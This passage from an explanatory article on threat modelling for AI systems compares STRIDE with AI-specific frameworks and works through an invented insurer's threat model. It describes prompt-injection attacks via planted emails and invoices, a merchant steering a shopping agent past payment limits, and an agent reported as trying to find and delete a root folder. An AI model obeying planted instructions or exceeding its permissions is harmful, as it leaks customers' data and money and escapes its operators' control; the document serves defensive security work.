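| Stolen computing time | Rarely | Budget and capacity | No, apart from costly messages from real customers |
| Agents that exceed their task | Yes, if their rights are too broad | Money, other people's systems | Usually |

EchoLeak, planted documents and false answers are the best examples for the claim that older threat-modelling methods miss these threats, because their harm comes from what a text means. Weight theft and stolen computing time are poor examples.

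### Account records can expose copying

A firewall or a login check doesn't analyse the meaning of a customer's message, so the premise about controls holds for any single request. It holds less well across thousands of requests, since account records helped Anthropic recognise the distillation campaigns. A company can therefore catch extraction with logs it already has, provided its threat model prompts somebody to check them. Those logs are little help against an attack like EchoLeak, which needed only one email.

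### Attacks that follow the rules, and flaws that are nothing new

Some attacks succeed even in systems designed to check every permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a shopping agent make payments within limits that the user has approved and digitally signed. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) show how a dishonest merchant can get round those limits. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed.

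In their scenario, the user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that such a purchase may need up to $80 of headroom. Its quote tool returns a price range of up to $80 and doesn't restrict who may receive the money. The shopping agent copies these terms into the authorisation. A second agent is supposed to object, but a recent change to its instructions lets it accept deviations that the context seems to justify. The user sees no warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid.

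The approval screen did show the $80 ceiling, so this was partly an ordinary case of misleading a customer. But no check on connections, machines or access rights would have found anything wrong.

Another objection is that many AI incidents are ordinary software failures. For example, ChatGPT leaked users' data in March 2023. Sophos blames a misconfigured Redis data store, while *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with open-source software that ChatGPT depended on. Neither explanation involves the model. After reviewing 198 works, Moia and colleagues conclude that systems built on language models face the same threats as ordinary software, plus some of their own.

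One of the AP2 attacks supports this objection too. A fraudster with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent, which fills in a field describing how risky the payment is. The fraudster has the agent enter a low risk score and a false statement that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. The payment services accept both because nobody verifies the field. A web shop makes the same mistake when it accepts a price sent by the customer's browser without checking it.

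The objection holds for the Drift breach, the Dialogflow flaw and probably Meta's support assistant, but it doesn't explain EchoLeak or a planted supplier's manual. It's also impossible to tell from published incidents which kind is more common, because a company may never notice that its assistant has followed a planted review, whereas one that finds a stolen token knows it has had a breach.

### Assets that the usual list leaves out

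Security teams usually try to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity traditionally means that nobody has altered data without permission. A shop's data can meet that standard while its AI assistant promises refunds that the shop doesn't owe.

Naor Penso, the security chief of the computing company Cerebras, keeps the three goals but widens them. In Help Net Security's *AI isn’t one system, and your threat model shouldn’t be either*, he extends integrity to poisoned models and unlawful bias, confidentiality to the model itself, and availability to slowdowns that halt a business. The old list can therefore cover most of the new assets, but only if someone adds them. Penso does not include whether answers are true.

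Penso thinks another assumption fails first, which is that the same input always produces the same output. A team can check once whether a firewall blocks a port and expect the same result tomorrow. But an AI model that resists a prompt injection once may follow it on a later attempt, so the threat model needs to record a success rate instead of a pass.

### Does STRIDE already have room for AI threats?

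A stronger objection is that STRIDE's categories are broad enough to cover most AI threats. Sophos maps poisoned training data to tampering, and model extraction and membership inference to information disclosure. A supplier that delivers a malicious model falls under spoofing. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which concerns a common protocol for connecting models to tools, reports that another taxonomy assigns all 38 of its threats to STRIDE categories.

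However, classifying a known threat is much easier than thinking of it. Sophos's table puts prompt injection under spoofing and tampering, while the accompanying text puts it under spoofing and information disclosure. The inconsistency is harmless if the team has already thought of prompt injection, but none of these three categories would necessarily bring it to mind. *MCPThreatHive* argues that STRIDE assumes predictable software and doesn't naturally capture attacks that influence a model's reasoning. This can be true even if such attacks fit a STRIDE category, because a team may not think of an attack just by looking at the category.

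Aviv and colleagues tested how many threats STRIDE can suggest. They had already used MAESTRO, a newer method for systems of AI agents, to compile a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. They gave it a description of the system but not the catalogue. It produced 124 threat scenarios. A second language model compared these with the 48 threats, and the researchers checked every match.

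| Type of threat | In the catalogue | Fully found | Partly found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning of a transaction | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Misused authority | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Suppliers and sources of trust | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mismatched or reused transaction data | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Missing accountability | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **48** | **19** | **13** | **16** |

STRIDE-GPT fully or partly identified two-thirds of the threats. It did best on misused authority, which resembles STRIDE's elevation of privilege, and worst on missing accountability, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six threat types. Two outside reviewers judged the 16 threats it missed to be real and distinct from the others.

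The test favours MAESTRO because the researchers used it to write the answer key. All 124 scenarios matched something in the catalogue, so STRIDE-GPT added nothing new, but any threats that both methods missed remain unknown. A single run per deployment doesn't show how much the results vary. The training data for STRIDE-GPT's language model may also have covered AI attacks, in which case a person with only the six STRIDE categories might do worse. An experienced security engineer might do better.

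Other criticisms concern how STRIDE handles agents. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, points out that STRIDE's categories don't identify who acts or whether anyone authorised the action. This matters when an agent uses its own valid account to exceed its task. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), from the security company Bishop Fox, adds that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, so a team can't easily tell which STRIDE checks apply. It gives the example of an agent that books flights. If the agent only looks up approved airlines in an internal database, it faces nearly the same threats as ordinary software would, and STRIDE is enough. Once the agent can buy tickets from outside websites, the team also has to consider the text those websites return.

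Microsoft reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. Analysts using STRIDE check one part of the diagram at a time, so they can easily overlook these gaps, though Hernan and colleagues had already warned about this in 2006.

### What remains of the claim

A threat model confined to networks, hosts and identities will usually miss attacks that work through the meaning of text the system allows in, and false answers that the model gives without any attacker's involvement. It should still cover stolen tokens, exposed servers and, if the team knows the weights file exists, stolen weights.

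A STRIDE review of the whole application can cover most AI attacks, although the team may need AI-specific examples to think of them. Unintentional errors don't fit naturally into STRIDE, because each of its six threat types describes the violation of a security property. Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat covers these errors, so the team can add them by listing correct answers as an asset. Companies therefore have good reason to widen their threat models, but the evidence doesn't show that they should abandon their existing methods.

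### What practitioners protect and assess

Whether companies really leave these assets out is a question about practice, and the surveys answer it only indirectly.

The most detailed one, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), is now partly out of date. It reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 people who worked on AI, which examined whether companies gave outsiders the access that academic attacks assume. About a third of respondents let outsiders send inputs to the model and see its outputs, while a quarter gave no access to the data, the model or its outputs. Only 6.6% had publicly accessible training data, but nearly half tuned models that came from someone else, which gives an attacker another way to poison them.

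Research on model theft matched practice poorly. Of 40 papers, 25 assumed that the attacker could send between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12% of respondents allowed outsiders a number in that range. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Even a limit below 100 may not protect a simple linear score.

Grosse and colleagues also found no link between respondents' knowledge of security and the access their companies allowed. Their survey measures exposure, not which threats teams write down. It left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies that rent a language model.

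More than 60 organisations contributed to a later survey on threat modelling itself, and 88% of respondents used STRIDE, according to Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*. IriusRisk's *State of Threat Modeling Report* adds that most companies combined STRIDE with parts of at least three other methods, so adding an AI-specific method would be normal practice for these teams. Ordinary companies may do less, because the respondents came from a community of people interested in threat modelling.

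The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* reports that the share of companies assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 2026 figure includes 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once. About a third of companies have no process for checking a tool's security before deploying it.

In an earlier survey, the security company SandboxAQ asked more than 100 security leaders in the US and Europe a stricter question. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that only 28% of their organisations had carried out a full AI-specific assessment, although 79% already used AI in production. SandboxAQ sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in a low figure. Neither survey's figures show which threats the assessments covered, so a company could have answered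 yes after checking only a supplier's encryption and login system.

Interviews give a better idea of what people worry about. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. The most common concern was inaccuracy, which 19 raised. Ten mentioned attacks on the tools and data an agent can reach, or damage the agent itself might do to them. In one case, the company's cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, which holds everything else on a system. Eight developers worried that an agent would break its rules, which they typically wrote as instructions to the model.

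The developers therefore treated correct answers as something to protect. If a security team's threat model leaves them out, other people in the company may still know to protect them. However, Lee and colleagues chose people who had already worked on the risks of agents, all at one large company with an AI ethics board. Even these developers had no reliable way to tell whether their controls worked, and many of the controls made the agent less useful by restricting what it could do.

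### What each newer aid is for

The newer frameworks do different jobs, so a company doesn't have to pick a single winner.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers or researchers have used against AI systems. *MCPThreatHive* describes it as the AI supplement to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary attack techniques. ATLAS helps a team judge whether a suspected attack is realistic and anticipate what an attacker might do next. Because it records observed techniques, it is weaker on attacks that nobody has reported yet, and it isn't designed to catch a company's honest mistakes.

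OWASP's 2025 list of common weaknesses in language-model applications has ten entries, including prompt injection, excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) and misinformation. OWASP's separate list for agents includes goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The lists are quick to use in a meeting, but they don't describe a particular company's system. Model theft doesn't appear in any title on the 2025 list, so a team that reads only the titles could overlook it.

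MAESTRO divides an agent system into layers, and the team looks for threats within and between them. Bishop Fox lists seven: the underlying model, the data, the software framework that runs the agent, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the other agents and services around it. This can uncover threats that don't appear in a simple diagram, but it takes a lot of work. Aviv and colleagues' catalogue of 48 threats, for example, covers just one payment protocol.

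Such a long list needs ranking, but STRIDE doesn't rank threats. Aviv and colleagues scored their threats with a separate system, AIVSS, and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. Eight other raters scored a sample of 25 threats, and their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement shows that people can apply the scoring consistently, but not that attackers will use the highest-ranked threats.

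A threat can fit more than one MAESTRO layer, just as it can fit more than one STRIDE category. Bishop Fox's article, for example, puts an agent with excessive permissions in the security and compliance layer in one place and in the infrastructure layer in another. Hernan and colleagues' advice not to worry about labels applies to MAESTRO too.

NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life when they occur. It is most useful when people need to agree on terms, for example when a contract requires a supplier to test for poisoning. It doesn't give a procedure for analysing a company's own system.

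Adaptations of STRIDE keep its diagrams and add AI threats or assets. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. The extra letter is easy to remember, but a team still has to know which attacks to look for in that category. Bandara and colleagues also built software that suggests threats from a system diagram. They trained and tested it on about 1,200 artificial examples, so the results don't show how well it would work on a real company's diagram.

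| Aid | Question it helps a team answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | What techniques have people used against AI systems? | New techniques and honest errors |
| OWASP's lists | Have we forgotten a common weakness? | How the company's own system fits together |
| MAESTRO | In which layer of an agent system could something go wrong? | Speed and simplicity |
| NIST AI 100-2 | What exactly do we mean by this attack? | A procedure for analysing a system |
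| Adapted STRIDE | Which AI threats belong on our existing diagram? | Depends on the threats and assets each version adds |

STRIDE and the OWASP list for language-model applications are probably enough to start with for a business with one support assistant. MAESTRO is worth the effort when several agents exchange messages or spend money.

### Three AI-aware methods applied to one company

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether methods designed for AI find the threats they should. The researchers worked with a small or medium-sized company whose system reads customers' emails and produces tailored market reports. Language models help to process PDF attachments, check incoming emails, prepare customer records and write the reports. The full diagram of the system had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27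 data flows and 2 outside parties.

The researchers searched the literature in June 2025 and narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight. From these they chose three methods suited to generative AI, all published in 2024. The AIaaS framework lists STRIDE threats for data, models, environments and processes. ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds prompts, trained models and other AI assets to the diagram, then uses software to suggest threats from sources including MITRE ATLAS.

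The researchers applied all three methods to the four processes that used AI and the data flowing in and out of them. They then compared the results with OWASP's ten categories.

| OWASP category | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
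| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Weaknesses in retrieval data | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

AI-aware methods can evidently miss many threats too, since even the best methods covered only four of the nine applicable categories. Some gaps may matter little, because a system that mostly reads emails and writes reports might have little power to misuse. Omitting misinformation is harder to justify, because the company sells information and a false market report could mislead a customer. Supply-chain threats are also relevant, because the system depends on Microsoft's automation tools and on OpenAI models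 hosted on Microsoft's cloud.

The comparison depends partly on how the researchers matched threats to categories, and they chose to count only clear matches. For instance, the AIaaS framework includes evasion attacks, in which an outsider crafts inputs to change a model's behaviour. A more generous reader might have counted these as prompt injection. The researchers also analysed only the AI-aided processes, so they may have missed supplier problems elsewhere in the system.

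The study did not compare the newer methods with ordinary STRIDE, so it can't show whether they improved on it. No one attacked the system to find out which threats were real. Because the study covered only one company and one system, the results are better evidence that such gaps can occur than of how often they do.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on all seven measures, including its ability to identify AI threats and the effort it would take to use regularly. All three methods scored lowest on finding threats that involve people as well as technology. The ratings were first impressions, because the staff hadn't applied the methods themselves.

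The ratings still suggest that the team learned something new from the exercise. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have spotted data leaks through cloud services on its own. When the researchers asked what would make the methods usable, the staff named templates, a short training session, clear owners for each task and a link to the ticket system they already used.

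## Building the extended threat model, with a worked example

A security team can extend its existing threat model in eight steps, keeping STRIDE and adding questions that STRIDE doesn't prompt. An invented insurer shows how the steps work. It sells home and motor insurance in the EU to 600,000 customers, and all the figures about it are invented too. Its security team knows of three AI systems:

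- A public support chatbot, running on a hosted model, handles 200,000 conversations a month. It answers questions about policies and can change a customer's phone number, email address and postal address.
- An internal assistant, also on a hosted model, reads employees' email and claims files and drafts replies.
- A claims-scoring model estimates how likely a claim is to need investigation. The insurer tuned an open-weight model on 12 years of its own claims, and 80 brokers can query the result through an interface.

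### Who has to be in the room

Microsoft describes AI threat modelling as shared work for engineering, product and design. The consultancy Pivot Point Security (2026) suggests involving IT, cybersecurity, operations, privacy, compliance, data science and legal. Neither list includes customer service, whose staff are often the first to hear about wrong answers and know which stories fraudsters tell.

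At the insurer, the security lead runs the sessions. The chatbot's product manager knows what happens when a customer has lost access to their old email address. A data scientist knows where the copies of the claims model are and how precise the brokers' scores are. A lawyer can say which promises might bind the company and what its contracts with brokers and suppliers allow. A customer service supervisor brings real complaints. When the team decides which risks to accept, it also needs somebody who can approve spending or switch off a feature.

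### Step 1: List every AI system, including unapproved ones

If the team only asks departments what they use, it will miss tools that people don't think of as AI or don't want to admit to using. It should also check invoices, expense claims, login records, browser extensions and website plugins. The release notes of ordinary office software are worth reading too, because suppliers add AI features to existing products. The team should promise not to punish anyone who reports an unapproved tool.

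The insurer finds three more systems. A claims handler has been pasting doctors' letters into a free public chatbot to summarise them. The phone system's supplier has switched on automatic call summaries. The marketing site has a "Summarize with AI" button of the kind Microsoft counted in February. The team removes the button and blocks the free chatbot the same day. It also shows the handler how to summarise letters with the approved assistant, because otherwise the handler would probably turn to another free tool.

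For each remaining system, the team records the model and its supplier, the data it uses, the tools it can call, who can send it text, where its output goes and who is responsible for it.

Not every system needs the full procedure. *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, lists criteria for judging the impact of an AI system, including the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data, how far the system acts on its own, and whether the business could continue without it. The insurer writes half a page on the call summaries and carries out the remaining steps for the chatbot, the assistant and the claims model.

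### Step 2: Extend the data-flow diagram

The insurer's old diagram shows the chatbot as one circle between the web server and the customer database. The team replaces that circle with the parts that assemble the prompt, fetch documents, call tools and display answers, and does the same for the other two systems. Microsoft advises teams to map the system as it really operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. One way is to take a logged conversation and trace every piece of text that entered the model's input.

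| | Support chatbot | Internal assistant | Claims-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or data from outside | Customers' messages | Emails and attachments from anyone | Claims that brokers submit |
| Stores | System prompt, policy documents | System prompt, mailboxes, claims files | Past claims, used in training |
| Memory | None between conversations | Notes on each employee's work | None |
| Tools | Policy lookup, change of contact details | File search, draft reply | None |
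| Where the output goes | Customer's screen, support staff's transcript screen | Employee's screen, draft emails | Brokers, the insurer's own claims queue |

The new diagram shows two flows that the old one left out. Chat transcripts open in support staff's browsers, so text that a stranger has influenced reaches employees with access to customer records. Brokers' claims also become training data for the next version of the claims model, so a broker can influence the model as well as query it.

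The claims model needs a second diagram for its training. No Starch Press uses separate diagrams for a model that people reach only through an API and for the environments where engineers train and deploy a model. The insurer can't draw the training environment for its two hosted models, so it asks the supplier about them.

### Step 3: List the assets and write "never do" rules

The insurer's assets include its claims files, employees' mailboxes, tuned model weights and AI budget, as well as the behaviour of the claims model and the correctness of the chatbot's answers. Customers' contact details are more valuable than they look, because whoever controls a customer's email address can receive login codes and letters about payouts.

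Microsoft says that being explicit about assets forces a team to ask which actions a system should never take. The insurer writes five rules:

- The chatbot never changes contact details until the customer has confirmed the change through the old ones or passed an identity check by staff.
- The chatbot never says whether a particular loss is covered.
- The assistant never sends anything outside the company by itself.
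- The assistant never loads a web address that came from an email.
- Nobody refuses a claim because of its score alone.

Each rule has to be specific enough for somebody to check, which "Handle personal data carefully" is not. The team also notes what enforces each rule. Code can enforce the confirmation step and both limits on the assistant. It can only partly enforce the rule about cover, by passing likely questions to a person, and it will miss some. The last rule depends on claims staff, who may come to trust the score. The team therefore also lists breaches of these two rules as threats, since both are likely.

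If a company can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people affected, Microsoft recommends rethinking the feature instead of accepting the risk by default. If the insurer couldn't build the confirmation step, for example, it should take the contact tool away from the chatbot.

### Step 4: Name the adversaries and the accidents

For each adversary, Microsoft asks who they are, what they want and how the system could help them. A fraudster wants other people's payouts, and the chatbot could help by changing those people's contact details. A dishonest repair garage wants its inflated claims to escape investigation, and could use a friendly broker's login to learn which descriptions lower the score. A rival insurer might want the whole claims model, which a departing data scientist could copy. An adversary with an employee's email address can put text in front of the assistant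 without having an account.

Microsoft also describes three patterns of accidental misuse. People may overestimate the system, use it for something its designers didn't intend, or accept its output without checking. At the insurer, a customer might treat the chatbot's reply as expert advice on flood cover. A broker might use the claims score to decide what to charge new clients, although nobody has tested it for that. A claims handler might stop reading claims with low scores.

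The description of an accidental threat needs to name a trigger in place of an adversary. For example, "The chatbot gives outdated information" is too vague to act on, while "The policy wording changes on 1 January and the old document stays in the store" shows the team what to prevent.

### Step 5: Ask the same questions at every boundary

The team still checks each part of the diagram for STRIDE threats. Wherever text or data crosses a trust boundary, it also asks:

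1. Who can supply this, and how do we know?
2. What could happen if a model treats it as an instruction?
3. What could happen if it is false or out of date?
4. Whose rights does the next part of the system use?
5. Who or what will act on the output?
6. What could somebody learn from thousands of requests that they couldn't learn from one?
7. How much could a single request or task cost?
8. Which log would show that something had gone wrong?

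At the boundary between the chatbot and the contact tool, the team asks whose permissions the tool uses. The tool runs under an account that can edit all 600,000 customers' records, and it relies on the chatbot to supply the customer number. Anyone who can steer the chatbot could therefore direct the tool to another customer's record.

At the boundary where outside email reaches the assistant, the team considers a repair garage's invoice that contains hidden instructions to copy other customers' details into the reply. The assistant can't send the reply on its own, but an employee in a hurry might send it after reading only the first lines.

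The team finds that the brokers' interface gives scores to two decimal places and lets brokers send unlimited queries. The logs record only which brokerage made a query, so after a theft the insurer couldn't tell which employee had collected the answers.

A team can then compare its findings with a published list of attacks to see what it has missed. NIST (2026) released a new draft of its taxonomy on 9 November, with a separate index of attacks on AI agents. The public can comment until 18 December, so the categories may still change.

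### Step 6: Rank the threats

One way to rank threats is to multiply each one's expected frequency by its cost. If 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's 200,000 monthly conversations contains a wrong promise, the insurer can expect 20 a month. If 1 in a million leads to an account takeover, the insurer can expect one every five months. Suppose a wrong promise about a fee or deadline costs €300 to put right, and a takeover costs €15,000 in stolen payouts and investigation. The expected losses are then €6,000 a month from wrong promises and €3,000 a month from takeovers.

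| Threat (all figures invented) | Expected frequency | Cost of each event | Expected loss per month | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email hijacks the assistant and claims files leak | Once in 5 years | €600,000 | €10,000 | High |
| The chatbot makes a wrong promise about a fee or deadline | 20 a month | €300 | €6,000 | Low |
| A broker extracts the claims model | Once in 4 years | €240,000 | €5,000 | Medium |
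| Code in a chat transcript steals a support login | Once in 10 years | €480,000 | €4,000 | High |
| A fraudster takes over a customer's account | Once in 5 months | €15,000 | €3,000 | High |
| Somebody steals the tuned weights | Once in 20 years | €480,000 | €2,000 | Medium |

For systems used at massive scale, Microsoft rejects multiplying impact by likelihood, and instead uses impact to set the priority and likelihood to shape the response. A company may rely on people to escalate and review rare but severe failures, but frequent failures need automated controls. The insurer rates impact as high if people outside the company could lose money, privacy or control of an account, medium if the harm would fall only on the company but could cost it more than €100,000 in one event, and low otherwise. It rates wrong promises about fees as low because it honours them.

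The two methods differ most on the chatbot threats. Multiplication ranks wrong promises second and account takeovers fifth. Microsoft's rule moves takeovers into the top group and puts wrong promises last.

The case for multiplication is that it gives the insurer a figure to compare with the price of a control. It also ranks threats within a group, which matters here because half the threats have a high impact. Without it, a team that can imagine a disaster for every threat has no way to decide what to do first.

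Microsoft argues that a one-in-a-million event may happen thousands of times a day in a global product, so multiplying a severe impact by a tiny likelihood understates the risk. This is a good objection to using the likelihood per conversation, but the insurer's table uses events per month, which already accounts for scale. The insurer also has only 200,000 conversations a month, far fewer than a global product would.

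The better reason to follow Microsoft's rule is that nobody knows how likely an attack is. Even if the insurer ran 10,000 realistic test conversations with no takeovers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 60 takeovers a month. Attacks also don't arrive at a steady rate, because once a method works, attackers share and repeat it, as they did with Meta's support assistant.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that fraudsters will take over 2,000 accounts before anyone notices. At €15,000 each, that would cost €30 million. The expected loss is €600,000 a year, or €50,000 a month, which moves takeovers from fifth place to first. Multiplying probability by cost can account for rare disasters, but only if the team thinks to include them, and the result depends on a guess.

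The insurer uses both methods. It groups threats by impact, so that a low likelihood estimate can't push a severe threat to the bottom of the list, and then ranks the threats in each group by expected loss. It also splits false answers into two entries and puts the more serious one in the high-impact group, because wrongly telling a customer that their house has flood cover could cost them far more than €300.

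### Step 7: Choose the controls

Expected loss is most useful for deciding what to do about frequent, cheap failures. The insurer could have the chatbot take fees and deadlines from a database, which would cost €2,500 a month and save €4,500 if it prevented 15 of the 20 wrong promises. The insurer chooses this over having an employee check every conversation before the customer sees the answers. Even at one minute per conversation, checking would take more than 3,300 hours a month and cost about €100,000 at €30 an hour.

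Microsoft's rule could mislead the insurer about account takeovers if the insurer read it to mean that people can deal with rare events as they arise. A confirmation message to the old email address is cheap and works even if no one has noticed an attack, so the insurer should automate it even if it expects only two or three takeovers a year. People still need to investigate any attacks that get through.

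TechTarget's *Use AI threat modeling to mitigate emerging attacks* suggests adding text after the user's prompt to override malicious instructions. This is easy to do, but the model may not follow the added text, so the insurer shouldn't lower its estimate of the remaining risk because of it.

TechTarget also mentions transferring a risk to a cyber insurer. A policy may cover the cost, but it doesn't remove the policyholder's responsibility. EIOPA holds insurers ultimately responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they develop with outside suppliers.

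Controls have drawbacks. Microsoft lists added complexity, slower responses, and the work of logging, reviewing and approving. The team should record the drawbacks beside each control, so that anyone who later wants to remove it can see what the company had agreed to accept.

### Step 8: Assign owners and record what remains

Each threat needs one named owner with the authority to change the feature or switch it off. The table gives job titles, but the insurer's copy has names.

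| Threat | Who or what could cause it | Main controls | Owner | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hijack through what the assistant reads:** an email makes it put other customers' details in a reply | Anyone who can email an employee | Search only the files for the claim in hand; warn if a draft mentions another customer | Head of claims | Details from the same claim can still reach the wrong person |
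| **Hijack through the page:** code in a transcript steals a support login | Any visitor to the website | Show answers as plain text on every screen | Web manager | A new screen may lack this protection |
| **Hijack through the contact tool:** a fraudster takes over an account | Fraudsters | Take the customer number from the login; confirm through the old contact details; hold payouts for 72 hours after a change | Chatbot product manager | A fraudster may already control the old mailbox, or persuade staff by phone |
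| **Misinformation:** wrong statement about cover | A customer's question, an outdated document | Pass questions about cover to a person | Customer service manager | Some questions will slip through |
| **Extraction** of the claims model | A broker, or somebody with a broker's login | Show three bands instead of a score; allow each brokerage 2,000 queries a month; give each user a login | Head of data science | One brokerage could still collect 24,000 answers a year |
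| **Weight theft** | A departing employee, an intruder | Keep few copies; require two people to approve access | Head of data science | Two people could cooperate, and the file is small enough to leave in seconds |
| **Poisoned training data** | A dishonest broker | Train only on settled claims; compare each version with the last | Head of data science | Undetected fraud stays in the data |
| **Misinformation:** wrong promise about a fee or deadline | An outdated document, an invented answer | Take figures from a database; let staff honour promises up to €500 | Customer service manager | About five wrong promises a month |

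For each accepted risk, the insurer needs to record who accepted it, when they will review it and what would trigger an earlier review. For example, the customer service manager accepts five wrong promises a month and will review that decision on 30 June, or sooner if the number rises above ten.

Some risks are too large for the owner to accept alone. A product manager can't accept a possible €30 million loss from mass account takeovers on the company's behalf. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes using risk registers to carry risks from individual systems up to a company-wide risk profile. The insurer copies the mass takeover risk into its company-wide register and leaves the small promises in the team's own table.

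Insurers' existing functions should also check the work. In a note on EIOPA's opinion, the European actuaries' association AAE (2025) names the board, which is accountable, as well as compliance, audit, the data protection officer and the actuarial function. A company may add an AI officer or committee. These functions can question an entry, but they shouldn't replace its owner, because a committee can't act quickly enough when a chatbot has to be switched off in the middle of the night.

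Pivot Point Security advises rethinking the threat model whenever somebody adds a tool or a data source. Letting the assistant send emails by itself, for example, would break one of the insurer's "never do" rules and make the first threat in the table much worse. A new version of a hosted model should also prompt a review, even if nothing else has changed.

### What to ask a model supplier

According to EIOPA, insurers should obtain adequate information from suppliers about an AI system's capabilities, its limitations and the data used to train and test it. If a supplier withholds some of this to protect its intellectual property, the insurer can use contract clauses, outside audits or its own testing and monitoring. No Starch Press recommends assessing suppliers before adopting their technology and again while using it. The insurer's questions ask for facts it can check:

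| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which model is this, and what is it built on? | The exact version, the base model and the notice period for changes |
| What happens to our prompts and files? | How long the supplier keeps them, where, who can read them and whether it trains on them |
| If we tune the model, who controls the result? | Where the adapter is, who can use it and how we delete it |
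| How often does prompt injection succeed? | A rate on a named test, the number of attempts and the safeguards switched on |
| How do you detect copying and stolen keys? | The signs you monitor, the spending limits we can set and how to reach you at night |
| When would you tell us about a breach? | A deadline in hours, including for breaches at subcontractors |
| What shouldn't we use this for? | Known weaknesses, including in the languages our customers use |

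A reply such as "we use industry-leading safeguards" answers none of these questions. A medium-sized insurer can't force a large provider to rewrite its contract, but it can compare providers' published documents and keep sensitive data away from any provider that won't answer. The insurer also has to answer these questions itself, because it supplies the claims model to the brokers.

### What the law and official guidance require

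The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an AI threat model by law. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention threat models, but a company could hardly choose suitable measures without analysing its threats. The article also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which matters even without an attack.

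These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those for AI covered by EU product rules will start on 2 August 2028. An Annex III system put on the market before the duties start generally comes under them only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards.

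The insurer's claims model probably won't come under Article 15. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude motor and home insurance, and they exclude claims management even for health insurance. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

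The answer could change if the insurer adapted the score to price life or health cover. The system would then be high-risk even if it also detected fraud. If the insurer moved fraud detection into a separate system, that system would not be high-risk, but the pricing system still would be. The insurer should therefore reopen the threat model and call the lawyer if anyone proposes using the score for pricing.

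Financial law already gives the insurer a duty to manage these risks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which EIOPA cites, requires financial companies to have a framework for managing technology risk. EIOPA's opinion explains how this and other insurance laws apply to AI that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk, and includes cybersecurity among the areas to cover. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and creates no new requirements, but an insurer can expect its supervisor to have read it. The blog Burning Cost (2026) argues that British pricing teams shouldn't ignore it, since most large ones belong to groups with EU companies. It also considers the opinion's documentation template the closest any regulator has come to publishing a worked example for AI in non-life pricing.

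In the US, the most relevant NIST guidance is still in draft. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary Cyber AI Profile, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and protecting against attacks that use AI. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the profile recommends priorities and lists references but gives no specific instructions. NIST is still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page. It renamed the profile after an executive order in September told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

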